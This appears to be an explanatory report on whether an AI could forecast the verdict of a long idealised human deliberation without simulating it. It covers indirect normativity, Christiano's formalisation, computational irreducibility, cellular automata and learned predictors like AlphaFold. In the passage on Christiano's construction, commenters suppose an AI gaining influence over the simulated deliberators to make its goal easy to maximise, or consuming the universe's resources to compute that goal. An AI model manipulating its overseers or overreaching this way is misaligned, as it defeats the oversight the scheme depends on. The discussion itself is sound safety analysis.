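# Whether predicting a long human deliberation requires simulating it step by step

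## The question, and the AI proposals that raise it

Several proposals in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing harm, would have an AI aim at whatever a particular person would conclude after thinking for a very long time, instead of giving it a list of instructions. Suppose the founder of a charity puts an AI in charge of the fund and tells it to spend the money in the way she would endorse after fifty years of undisturbed thought. Two applications arrive, one from a hospital that needs a new wing and one from a research institute whose work will pay off in a century, if at all. Both applications expire on Friday, so the AI has to choose long before the founder could finish that thinking.

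So the AI has to work out what she would conclude without waiting for her to finish thinking. It could build a model of her brain, run it through fifty years at high speed and read off the result. Or it could reason about her without simulating her, roughly as an old friend can often tell what she will decide before she has thought it over. Can anyone know the end of a long deliberation without working through its stages, including the dull and unhappy ones?

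In this report, the *deliberator* is the person, real or emulated, whose long reflection somebody wants to predict. Her *verdict* is the conclusion she states at the end, and the *trajectory* is the full sequence of intermediate states that leads to it. An *emulation* is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that person would. *Simulation* means computing each intermediate state in order, in enough detail to determine the next one. A *forecast* is a statement of the verdict, or of probabilities over verdicts, reached without simulation. Having an emulation doesn't require simulating the whole deliberation, since an AI could store a complete emulation of the deliberator and never run it for longer than an afternoon.

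### Indirect normativity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of writing the values down. The approach is attractive because nobody has a complete list of human values and people disagree about the partial ones. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares the AI to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs. He still has a definite goal, and he acts on his best guess while he keeps finding out more about her.

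Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI safety, proposed a related idea called extrapolated volition, which is what a mind would want if it knew more, had longer to consider moral arguments and understood itself better. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets but would no longer want it after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. In another example, a person campaigns to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes he is acting out of kindness, but would stop if he could see a printout of his emotions and notice the bitterness in it.

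Whether anyone should defer to such a verdict is a separate dispute. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that a person's idealised values do not give her an authoritative standard, because she cannot forever try to approximate the self she would become and must at some point make herself into someone. One can accept that argument and still ask whether the verdict is predictable. But if several future selves are equally open to the founder, "what she would conclude" may not refer to a single conclusion until someone specifies in much more detail the conditions under which she thinks.

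### Christiano's construction

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, proposes a precisely specified goal for an AI. To his knowledge, it was the first such goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, the LessWrong post announcing the essay, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that people could now state their objections concretely. The proposal hands the philosophy over to a hypothetical thinker because, he argued, people under threat of catastrophe should spend their effort on staying alive and leave what philosophy they can to someone with more time.

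The construction starts with high-resolution data that researchers collect about a real human brain. It defines H as the simplest mathematical system that would match those data. Nobody has to find H to define it, just as "the tallest person alive in 1900" refers to someone no one can now identify.

The definition also gives H an idealised computer, T, with no limits on speed or memory, to use while deliberating. T is routine to specify. Someone replying in the LessWrong thread pointed out that the mathematical definition of a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) would do, as would a formal specification of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory. H might accidentally start a program that never finishes, which would hang the whole deliberation. Christiano was willing to include a safety net that would let H run anything taking less than, say, a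 million years without risk of a crash. He would not cap the length of every computation, because he wanted H to be able to run arbitrarily long ones.

With T, H can copy himself, emulate other people for company and collaboration, and eventually run minds quite unlike present human ones. The "hundred years" in Christiano's informal opening example therefore greatly understates how much deliberation could take place. With unlimited computing power, H's deliberation may take more steps than any physical machine could carry out. If so, an AI that adopted this goal could not simulate the deliberation and would have to forecast its result instead.

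The last part is the output, U. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. *Superintelligence 21* summarises Bostrom's account of the proposal, in which the virtual human reports his value function and the AI tries to maximise it. In Christiano's own account, in the *formalizing value extrapolation* thread, the process can instead do anything before it outputs a single number, which the AI aims to control. That number can reflect the AI's conduct, because H and his colleagues may simulate the AI, watch it reasoning, including about them, and decide how much reward to give.

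A commenter worried that an AI in this position might gain influence over the deliberators and get them to output something easy to maximise. A second commenter answered that the process should take no input from the AI and should output its result blindly. Christiano replied that the people inside would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because that is how they would control it. The second commenter objected that they could give it a goal to work on without letting it in. Christiano's version could make prediction circular, because the founder in her thirtieth year of thought might be studying the AI that is predicting what she will think in her fiftieth.

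### Defining a deliberation and computing it

In principle, none of this requires anyone to carry out the deliberation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on Christiano's proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which can be defined in one line but is far harder to compute exactly.

The essay's comparison can be taken a little further. Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896 that the number of primes below a large N is close to N divided by its natural logarithm, a result called the prime number theorem. Here that estimate is off by only about one part in 10^30, and computing it doesn't require examining any primes. But the estimate can't show whether the count is odd or even, and no known method could determine that on any computer that could exist. So even when something is exactly defined, some questions about it can be easy to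 answer and others practically impossible. There may be no comparable theorem for predicting what a person, such as the founder of a charity, would decide.

In the *formalizing value extrapolation* thread, one commenter offered the reassurance that an AI told to follow the utility function that some program would output does not have to run the program, only to reason about its likely outputs. A reply said that the AI might have to run it in practice, and that if this took all the resources in the universe, the AI might consume the universe to do it. Defining the AI's goal this way determines the right answer, but not how much computation it takes to find it. For some processes, there is a mathematical case that finding the outcome takes as much computation as running the process itself, a property known as computational irreducibility.

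Christiano answered that an AI could hold well-founded beliefs about U without grasping its exact form. If the AI can carry out any reasoning that humans can, then it can tell, as they can, that U would probably rate torturing people as bad, and so avoid it. A commenter challenged that condition by proposing a different definition. It replaces the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the original except by trying possibilities one after another, and the definition of H begins with that search. The new definition picks out the same brain and so the same U, which still rates torture as bad. But an AI that had only the formal definition and could not break the hash would have no way to learn this.

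Christiano's side replied that the AI could notice that humans predict one another rather well, and then borrow their models or ask them. The commenter doubted that an AI with modest hardware could form a usable model of a human or ask the right questions. That doubt was more reasonable in 2012 than it is now that language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing. The hash argument still supports a narrower point, that a definition does not supply the evidence needed for a forecast. I think "correct" is too strong a word for a point that rests on a thought experiment, but it is hard to rebut. The founder's AI would do better with her letters and past grants than with a perfect mathematical description of her brain that it could not run.

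### Transcript, verdict and odds

An AI might try to predict the transcript of the deliberation, meaning everything the founder would think or write over the fifty years, including the dead ends. It might try to predict only the verdict, hospital or institute. Or it might estimate a probability distribution over verdicts, say 70 per cent that she ends up endorsing the hospital wing and 30 per cent that she comes to regard it as a serious mistake. The transcript is far harder to predict, because it contains both the verdict and the reasoning that led to it, and almost none of that reasoning can be inferred from the verdict alone. The AI doesn't need the transcript to act on Friday.

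The AI may not need the verdict either. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, gives a compact version of the idea, in which U′(a) stands for how good he would judge an action a to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI takes the action with the highest expected U′, which is the average of the scores the action would get under each possible verdict, weighted by the probability of that verdict. The AI should behave sensibly given its uncertainty about what the reflection would produce.

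The odds can matter more than the best single guess, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose paying for the hospital wing scores +10 if the founder would endorse it and −40 if she would think it a serious mistake, while keeping the money for now scores 0 either way. With a 70% chance that she would endorse paying and a 30% chance that she would think it a serious mistake, the expected score of paying is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the AI should keep the money for now. An AI that predicted only the most likely verdict would have paid.

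The 70 per cent may reflect what the AI doesn't know, an underspecified question, or both. If the definition fixes the brain, the surroundings and every input, and the computation involves no chance, then there is only one possible verdict and the odds express the AI's ignorance of it, as a mathematician might give odds on an unproved conjecture. But the definition may leave some details open. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that every choice about what to include in the model is a hidden decision about what counts as relevant to ethics, and that after hundreds of subjective years the conclusion could easily depend on each of these choices. In that case part of the uncertainty comes from the question, and more computing won't remove it until somebody makes the question more specific.

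### Why boredom and despair are the test case

Christiano discussed the deliberator's state of mind in the comments on his LessWrong post *formalizing value extrapolation*, where a commenter had objected to the hundred-year example. The commenter imagined kidnapping someone, putting him in a box and telling him to spend the rest of his life on a moral question with an obvious answer, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. He might grow resentful, develop a mental illness after the first ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. The commenter thought an emulation of him would feel exactly the same, and saw no easy fix, since one can't just cut out the parts of the brain responsible for boredom or resentment. Entertainment might distract him from the problem or change his values, and if the simulation ended as soon as he answered, he might think mostly about his approaching death.

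Christiano replied that the example left out the unlimited computer. He said that among the first things a person would do with it is build an extremely pleasant environment to work in, and then a community to work with. He granted that values might change in other ways. For example, someone surrounded by infinitely powerful computers would realise he was in a hypothetical situation, and might well revise his views on how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

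The pleasant environment solves the problem of the box, but it seems no more certain than a miserable one to leave the verdict unchanged. The same commenter noted that early decisions about the surroundings would shape later ones, so the process might be chaotic, and that a person with total control over his world would be strongly tempted to put the problem off indefinitely. Another commenter thought it far too hard for one person to build a working society of emulations while also keeping his own values from drifting.

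Boredom and despair make a good test because almost nobody wants them to affect the answer. The founder did not ask the AI to spend her money as she would after decades of solitary thought had worn her down. Yet either mood could change what she says. Boredom might lead her to stop in year twelve and announce whatever she believed at the time, and despair might make a century-long research programme look pointless. A forecaster can ignore these moods if they pass without changing her verdict. Otherwise the forecaster has to represent them, though perhaps only in summary rather than hour by hour.

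The definition could instead exclude the moods. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers the milder case of hunger. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which suggests modelling a person without hunger, but ethical beliefs depend on empathy, which in turn seems to depend on the capacity to suffer. A compromise would be to let the modelled person get hungry but make no decisions until she has eaten. Similarly, the founder could be allowed to despair, with her verdict taken only after the despair lifts. That changes which verdict counts as correct, and the AI must still predict what she believes afterwards. Under a stricter rule, she would never despair, and the AI would have to predict a kind of person nobody has observed, using evidence only from people who do get bored and unhappy.

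## Proofs that some steps cannot be skipped, and what they leave open

The mathematical case for having to run the whole deliberation goes back to Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who spent much of the 1980s studying very simple programs. He conjectured that for most processes, even someone who knows the rule cannot jump straight to the nth step, and he called such processes computationally irreducible. If the founder's thinking is like that, an AI cannot learn what she concludes in year fifty without computing years one to forty-nine.

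Wolfram's programs were cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each live (1) or dead (0). At every step, each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Under Rule 90, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now. A pattern that starts from a single live cell spreads by one cell on each side at every step, so simulating it to step n takes roughly n² cell updates.

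Pascal's triangle gives a much quicker way. Each number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, and Rule 90 does the same addition but keeps only whether the sum is odd or even. If we number every second cell of row n from the left edge, starting at zero, cell k is live exactly when C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k things from n, is odd. The cells in between are dead. At step 12, C(12,4) = 495, so cell 4 is live, and C(12,2) = 66, so cell 2 is dead. Neither calculation requires the eleven rows between the start and step 12.

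Even the multiplication is unnecessary, because a nineteenth-century theorem by Édouard Lucas implies that C(n,k) is odd exactly when n, written in binary, has a 1 wherever k has one. For example, 12 is 1100 and 4 is 0100, so C(12,4) is odd. C(12,2) is even because 2 is 0010, and 12 has a 0 where 2 has its 1. For a cell at step one billion, this method compares thirty binary digits, while simulation would take about 10^18 updates.

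Rule 30 looks no more complicated than Rule 90. A cell is live at the next step if its left neighbour is live and both the cell itself and its right neighbour are dead, or if its left neighbour is dead and at least one of the other two is live. From a single live cell, Rule 30 produces a pattern that looks random, and nobody knows a formula for the pattern's nth row. Rule 90 has a shortcut because the effects of different live cells simply add up. Under Rule 30 they interact, so that shortcut fails, but this doesn't prove that no other shortcut exists.

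### Chaos is a different obstacle

Some chaotic processes have an exact formula that skips the intermediate steps, even though chaos is often given as the reason long processes are unpredictable. A process is chaotic if tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. The logistic map, a standard toy model of a population that outgrows its food supply, computes each value from the last by x_{n+1} = r·x_n·(1 − x_n), and it is chaotic at r = 4. If the starting value is sin²θ, the next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle. After n steps the value is sin²(2^n·θ), which gives the thousandth value without computing the 999 before it.

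Any error in θ also doubles at each step. An error of one ten-billionth of a radian grows to more than a radian after 34 steps, and by then the forecast is useless. Getting the thousandth value right requires knowing θ to about 300 more decimal digits than are needed in the answer.

The founder's AI would need more computation to deal with irreducibility, but a more accurate measurement of her brain to deal with chaos. If her thinking is chaotic, even emulating all fifty years of it wouldn't reliably predict her verdict, because a small error in the brain scan could lead the emulation to a different one.

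### A precise definition

Wolfram's original idea was that the only way to reach the nth state is through all the earlier ones. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) points out that this is too strict if taken literally, because someone could compute a slightly altered version of every state and correct only the last one. That would avoid all the true intermediate states without saving any work, so it shouldn't count as a shortcut.

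Their definition treats the process as a function f, where f(n) is the state at step n, and considers all the Turing machines that could compute it. An *enumerating* machine writes out f(1), f(2), ..., f(n) in order, which amounts to simulation. Let T(n) be the time that the fastest enumerating machine takes, so that T(n)/n is the average time per step. An *approximation* of an enumerating machine writes out other intermediate results, each of which a fixed helper program can convert into the corresponding f(i) in much less time than one average step. The function is irreducible if every machine that computes f(n) for all n is an approximation, so that none can reach f(n) without producing results that are quickly convertible into all the earlier states.

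Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no machine can compute an irreducible function significantly faster than the fastest enumerating machine. They start with any machine that computes f and modify it so that it pauses at each intermediate result, runs the helper program and writes down the true f(i). There are n pauses, each much shorter than T(n)/n, so together they take much less than T(n). The modified machine is an enumerating machine, so it must take at least T(n). Since the pauses account for a negligible part of that time, the original machine must need almost all of it.

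Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, later loosened the definition. A function that equals 1 at every even step and follows an irreducible process at the odd ones still seems as if it should count as irreducible, even though half its values are trivial. Zwirn calls a function strongly irreducible if step-by-step computation is unavoidable for every n, and irreducible if it is unavoidable for infinitely many n. So a process could be proved irreducible in the weaker sense even if some of its outcomes were very easy to predict. He also has to assume that a fastest program exists, because Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some artificial problems, every program can be replaced by a much faster one.

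### What nobody has proved

Nobody has proved any natural system irreducible in this sense. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, describes even the existence of irreducible functions as an open problem, with a rigorous proof currently out of reach. Mathematicians can't yet settle the question for a row of cells that follows a one-line rule, so they are a long way from settling it for a brain.

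The list of candidates in the 2011 paper shows how easily a process can look irreducible when it isn't. One candidate is 2^n written in base 10, but squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1024 and skips nearly all the powers in between. Zwirn himself made a similar observation about powers of 3 two years later. The list also includes the nth prime, although number theorists have known since the nineteenth century how to count the primes below a limit without listing them. Modern versions of those methods find the nth prime in far fewer steps than writing out all the earlier ones would take. Rule 30 and Rule 110 are also on the list, and nobody has found a comparable shortcut for them.

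*Prediction* (2010) appears to contradict this, since it reports a proof that most dynamical systems produce irreducible data. It predates Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, so it must use a different one. Also, "most" means that the property holds with probability 1 for a system picked at random from all possible systems, so the proof establishes little about any particular system. Similarly, the decimal digits of almost every real number occur equally often in the long run, but nobody has proved this for pi.

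### What the existing theorems rule out

The time hierarchy theorem establishes that computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. For example, a machine can solve some problems in about n² log² n steps that no machine can solve in n². Zwirn and Delahaye derive from this that nobody can speed up a universal machine (one that runs any program it receives) by more than a factor of about log² n. So an AI can't have a method that speeds up every program beyond this limit.

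The usual proof constructs a program that simulates its predictor and then does the opposite of what the predictor predicts. An ordinary deliberation may contain no such program. Christiano's deliberator is harder to predict, because he has an unlimited computer and may run any program. If he makes his verdict depend on the output of a program that has no shortcut, the AI has no shortcut for predicting his verdict either.

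Rule 110 is the best-studied case of a simple process that can be as hard to predict as any program. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) shows how to encode a Turing machine and its tape contents in a starting row, made of a central pattern with one repeating pattern to its left and another to its right. Running Rule 110 from that row carries out the machine's computation. Researchers first thought that this would take exponentially longer than running the machine directly. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that it takes much less time, and *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) gives about t² log t steps of Rule 110 for t steps of the machine.

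This efficiency matters because it makes the prediction of Rule 110 *P-complete*. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be cheaply translated into it. According to *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), Rule 110 is the simplest one-dimensional automaton for which anyone has shown this. If a computer with a great many processors could leap to step t of Rule 110 in a time that grew only like a power of log t, then it could do the same for every problem in P. Most computer scientists think that impossible, though nobody has proved it. So P-completeness is strong but conditional evidence that Rule 110 has large *serial depth*, the number of steps that a computer has to do one after another however many processors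 it has. (The layers of a neural network limit the serial depth of what it can compute in a single pass.)

Together, the efficient construction and the time hierarchy theorem give a weaker conclusion that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. No method can predict Rule 110 from every starting row as quickly as the binary-digit test predicts Rule 90. Such a method would let someone encode an exponentially long computation in a short starting pattern and read off the result almost at once, which the theorem rules out. These results don't rule out smaller shortcuts, such as a method that needs only the square root of the usual number of cell updates.

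### The claim that living systems are irreducible

Azadi (2025) claims to prove, in the preprint *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, that biological systems with several interacting "organic codes" are necessarily irreducible. The biologist Marcello Barbieri uses the term "organic code" for a correspondence that the laws of physics alone don't determine, such as the one between triplets of DNA letters and amino acids. Any human being would be such a system, so if the proof worked, the founder's AI could not compute her exact future states without simulating her.

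Several steps fail in the argument that organic codes lead to autonomy, autonomy to the ability to run any program, that ability to undecidable questions about behaviour, and undecidability to irreducibility.

Azadi defines an autonomous agent as one that has internal states, acts partly on the basis of them, and can read from and write to its surroundings. A thermostat with a built-in timer meets these conditions but is not a universal computer. The theorem therefore adds the condition that the agent aims to achieve arbitrary goals. In the proof, Azadi then chooses the agent's rules so that it imitates a universal machine, with the environment as its unlimited memory. This shows that someone could build a universal computer that fits the definition, but not that everything that fits the definition is a universal computer. Azadi also asserts without argument that living systems fit it.

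The step from undecidability to irreducibility also has a gap. A question is undecidable if no program answers it correctly for every input, and the classic example is whether a given program will ever stop. Azadi supposes that a fast predictor exists and uses it to check, moment by moment, whether some event has happened yet. This procedure will eventually confirm the event if it happens, but can never confirm that it won't. To reach a contradiction, the proof needs a second procedure that confirms the negative answer, but it only supposes that one exists. Ordinary simulation could do the same checking more slowly, so the predictor's speed makes no difference to what is decidable. The founder's question also has a time limit. Whether she will *ever* endorse the hospital might be undecidable in some versions of the problem, but whether she endorses it within fifty years is decidable, because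 simulating those fifty years would settle it.

Some of Azadi's definitions also assume the conclusion. The definition of an "operationally closed" system requires that no algorithm can predict the system more efficiently than direct simulation, and the definition of a "biologically grounded" agent includes irreducibility. The theorem about living systems doesn't formally depend on these conditions, but anyone who applies the definitions to a person assumes the answer.

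The definition of irreducibility has the opposite fault. It requires the shortest program that produces the result from the input to have about as many bits as the process has steps. No fixed rule can meet that requirement over a long run. A program for Rule 30, for example, fits in a few lines whether it runs for ten steps or ten billion. So even Rule 110, which Azadi cites as an established case of irreducibility, doesn't meet the definition.

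Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources, which real systems lack, and that the link between small-scale processes and large-scale behaviour needs more work. The second limitation matters more here, because a verdict is large-scale behaviour. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) argues more modestly that the behaviour of living systems is predictable over short timescales, but unpredictable over evolutionary ones if a species' fate can depend on whether some environmental condition crosses a threshold. This doesn't settle the founder's case, because fifty years of one person's thinking is extremely short by evolutionary standards but very long by the standards of psychology.

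### From the theorems to a human verdict

Even if someone proved human deliberation irreducible in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense, the proof would cover only methods that give exactly the right answer every time. It would not limit how fast a method could be if it predicted the founder's verdict correctly nineteen times in twenty. The AI can tolerate a good deal of error because it can act on odds, as the hospital example showed.

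The results about time concern the worst case. P-completeness means that some starting rows of Rule 110 are hard to predict, and the proof uses elaborately engineered rows. It doesn't show whether a typical row is hard to predict, let alone a typical charity founder. Typical cases could still be hard, because some problems do seem to be hard on average, and modern cryptography depends on them. The theorems don't show whether human deliberations resemble those problems.

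The theorems also describe how computing time grows as n increases without limit, but the founder is one person who will think for fifty years. Zwirn and Delahaye note that for a single finite result, the fastest program is always the one that just prints it. For the founder, that program prints either "hospital" or "institute" and takes almost no time to run. So no theorem of this kind can establish that her particular verdict takes a long time to compute, though this doesn't help an AI that doesn't know which program is correct.

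The theory ignores constant factors for the same reason. A standard theorem shows how to make a Turing machine run, say, ten times faster by packing several symbols into one, and the theory treats the old and new machines as equally fast. But an AI that could get through fifty years of deliberation with the computation needed for five would save a great deal.

Lastly, the AI needs to predict only the founder's verdict, which is a very small part of the state of her brain after fifty years. A small answer isn't necessarily easier to get, since the difficulty depends on which part of the state one asks about. The P-complete problem for Rule 110 is already about a single cell. Zwirn and Delahaye rejected several earlier definitions of irreducibility because those definitions would have excluded functions with only yes-or-no answers, which may also be irreducible.

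### Predicting with less detail

*Coarse-graining* means replacing detailed states with a few summary quantities and predicting only those. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the familiar example of the air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but a simple equation relates pressure, volume and temperature. It concludes that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. That conclusion is too strong, because predicting the summary quantities doesn't make the detailed states any easier to predict. The gas law doesn't help anyone who wants to know where a particular molecule will be.

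Researchers can use cellular automata to test how often there is an easier question to find. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to coarse-grain all 256 of Wolfram's rules. They grouped cells into blocks of N, looked at the row only every N steps, and mapped each possible block to one of a smaller set of symbols. An attempt succeeded only if the symbols followed a rule of their own, so that summarising the row and then running the coarse rule gave exactly the same result as running the original rule and then summarising.

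They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for instance, produces a pattern that looks random. But if we divide the pattern into blocks of three cells and count a block as live only if all three cells are live, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays live only if it and both its neighbours are live. Stretches of live blocks then shrink by one block at each end per coarse step. We can therefore predict that a stretch of 21 live blocks with dead blocks on either side will be gone after 11 coarse steps, without simulating the rest of the pattern. Rule 184, a crude model of one-lane traffic, also has a useful coarse version that tracks empty road, moving traffic and jams instead of individual cars.

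*Prediction* reports that Rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable under coarse-graining, but hardly anyone would want the resulting forecast. The predictable version that Israeli and Goldenfeld found was Rule 0, under which every cell is dead after one step. It works because Rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010, so if the summary records only whether a block of five cells has that form, the answer after the first step is always no. Israeli and Goldenfeld call Rule 110 irreducible because it can run any program, but its irreducibility is still unproved under Zwirn's definition. The forecast is correct whether or not Rule 110 is irreducible.

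The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image and colour-swapped versions. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld say they suspect these failures were due to limited computing power. There are 65,534 ways to sort blocks of four cells into two non-empty groups, and more than four billion ways for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that at large enough scales almost every automaton has some coarse description.

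That argument offers a forecaster limited encouragement, because Israeli and Goldenfeld could accept any summary that worked, while the founder's AI has to predict whether she will choose the hospital or the institute. The AI needs a set of quantities that includes her verdict and whose future values depend only on their present ones. What she values most and her views on the research might form such a set, but if her mood in year twelve can change her verdict, the set has to include her mood too.

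Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish irrelevant from relevant detail. Irrelevant detail doesn't affect the later course of the process, so a forecaster can drop it whatever she wants to predict. Relevant detail does affect the later course, sometimes with effects that spread without limit, but a suitable summary of the process can stay the same regardless. In Rule 146, changing one cell in a block that isn't fully live can alter the pattern indefinitely, but the coarse pattern stays exactly the same as long as the block doesn't become fully live. Their other example is a chaotic process that ends up circling in one of two regions. Predicting its exact path is hopeless, but a coarse description may still show which region it ends up in. Whether human opinions settle in a comparable way is an empirical question.

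A bout of despair could be a detail of this kind, changing almost every later thought the founder has without changing her final decision about the hospital. Israeli and Goldenfeld construct an extreme case in which each cell holds a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. Predicting the whole row is at least as hard as predicting Rule 110, but the digits alone are predictable because the construction keeps the letters from ever affecting them. A person's moods may not be separate from her judgement in this way.

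## How learned predictors reach an outcome without the path

A *learned predictor* is a model trained on examples of inputs and outcomes to give the outcome directly. Learned predictors can already skip the steps of some very long processes for which nobody has found a formula like the one for Rule 90. They can do this in at least four ways, each relying on a different feature of the process. The founder's AI could use one of these ways only if her thinking has the feature it relies on.

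### Many paths to the same end

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, often within a fraction of a second. Simulating the folding is slow because each step covers only about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the final shape from the amino acid sequence without simulating the folding.

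This is possible because the folded shape is often an *attractor*, an end state that a process reaches from many starting points and by many paths. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen unravelled an enzyme with chemicals and found that it refolded and worked again once he removed them. When the end depends little on the route, a predictor can learn from finished examples which sequences go with which shapes. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had already worked out. It also compares the sequence with related ones from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to go with a mutation in the other, so amino acids that change together are probably neighbours.

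AlphaFold does much worse on fold-switching proteins, which can change between two stable shapes, for example in response to a signal in the cell. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) combined more than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold. They found a success rate of 35%, even though these proteins were probably in the training data, and they attribute some of the successes to memorised structures. An earlier preprint, *AlphaFold2 has more to learn about protein energy landscapes*, reported one success among eight fold switchers outside the training data, and that protein was related to one in the training data. Another of the eight was an engineered protein that changes shape with temperature. AlphaFold doesn't take temperature as an input, so nothing in its input indicates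 which of the two shapes someone is asking about.

AlphaFold's usual mistake with a fold-switching protein is to predict one of its two shapes consistently and confidently and miss the other, according to *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*. The review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that newer models still often struggle to predict how common each of a protein's shapes is. Another review, *Fold-switching proteins*, describes simulation as too computationally demanding for modelling even a single switch unless researchers already know both shapes.

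The founder's deliberation could also end in either of two ways. Perhaps most people like her eventually favour the hospital, while a sizeable minority settle on the institute. A predictor with AlphaFold's weakness would answer "hospital" for nearly all of them, but the AI needs the probability of each outcome.

### Compressing a search into a network

Programs that play chess or Go usually choose a move by searching through many possible continuations. Go offers about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can search every continuation. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European champion in 2015, used a *policy network* that takes a position and gives a probability for each move. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes training a policy network on 30 million positions from human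 games and then improving it through games against earlier versions of itself. Without any search, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

That network learned from human moves and from winning rather than by directly copying a search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did try to copy one. They used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in the positions from ten million games, which would take about 24 years if done one move at a time. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the scores. Their largest model reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against humans and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish.

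Chess and Go programs still play much worse without search. Their strength is measured in Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. Two other sources measure how much strength a program loses when it uses the same network without search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports this for AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned only from playing itself. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports it for a chess program built with modest computing power.

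| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model of Ruoss and colleagues, compared with the Stockfish it learned from | 2,299 | 2,711 | 412 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move (Ruoss and colleagues) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| Chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, 100,000 searches per move | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |
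| AlphaGo Zero, 5 seconds per move (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |

The ratings come from different groups of opponents, so only the differences within a row mean much. Even the smallest difference, 412 points, implies the network would score only about 9% against its teacher. The benefit of more search does shrink, though. In the third row, the last tenfold increase added just 137 points.

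The founder's AI doesn't have to win games, so a better comparison is how often the network picks the same move as the search. A small version of the chess model chose Stockfish's preferred move in about 63% of positions. That is impressive when there are roughly 30 legal moves, but predictions about the founder that were right only 63% of the time would be poor. Some of the misses may be moves that are almost as good, though.

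Ruoss and colleagues also found two failures that come from leaving out the path. A chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times, but their network receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a move risks a draw by repetition. This is a small case of *path dependence*, where the end of a process depends on the order or content of earlier events. The other failure occurs when the network is winning easily. Several moves then get the highest possible score, so the network may alternate between ways of winning and sometimes draws or even loses.

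Later networks are stronger. *Chessformer* (2026) compresses Leela Chess Zero into a model that plays without search, but its developers also use that model inside the full search engine for elite computer tournaments. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) identifies one weakness of training a network to play without search by copying a program that searches. The training games come from the stronger program, so the network's own play leads to different positions, which it saw less often in training.

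A network that gives its answer at once may still compute a few of the intermediate steps, though it may not always use them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's policy network with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. On a set of puzzles, the probe identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position, and evidence that the network evaluates several lines of play. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that what the network has learned about which moves are usually good can override this look-ahead.

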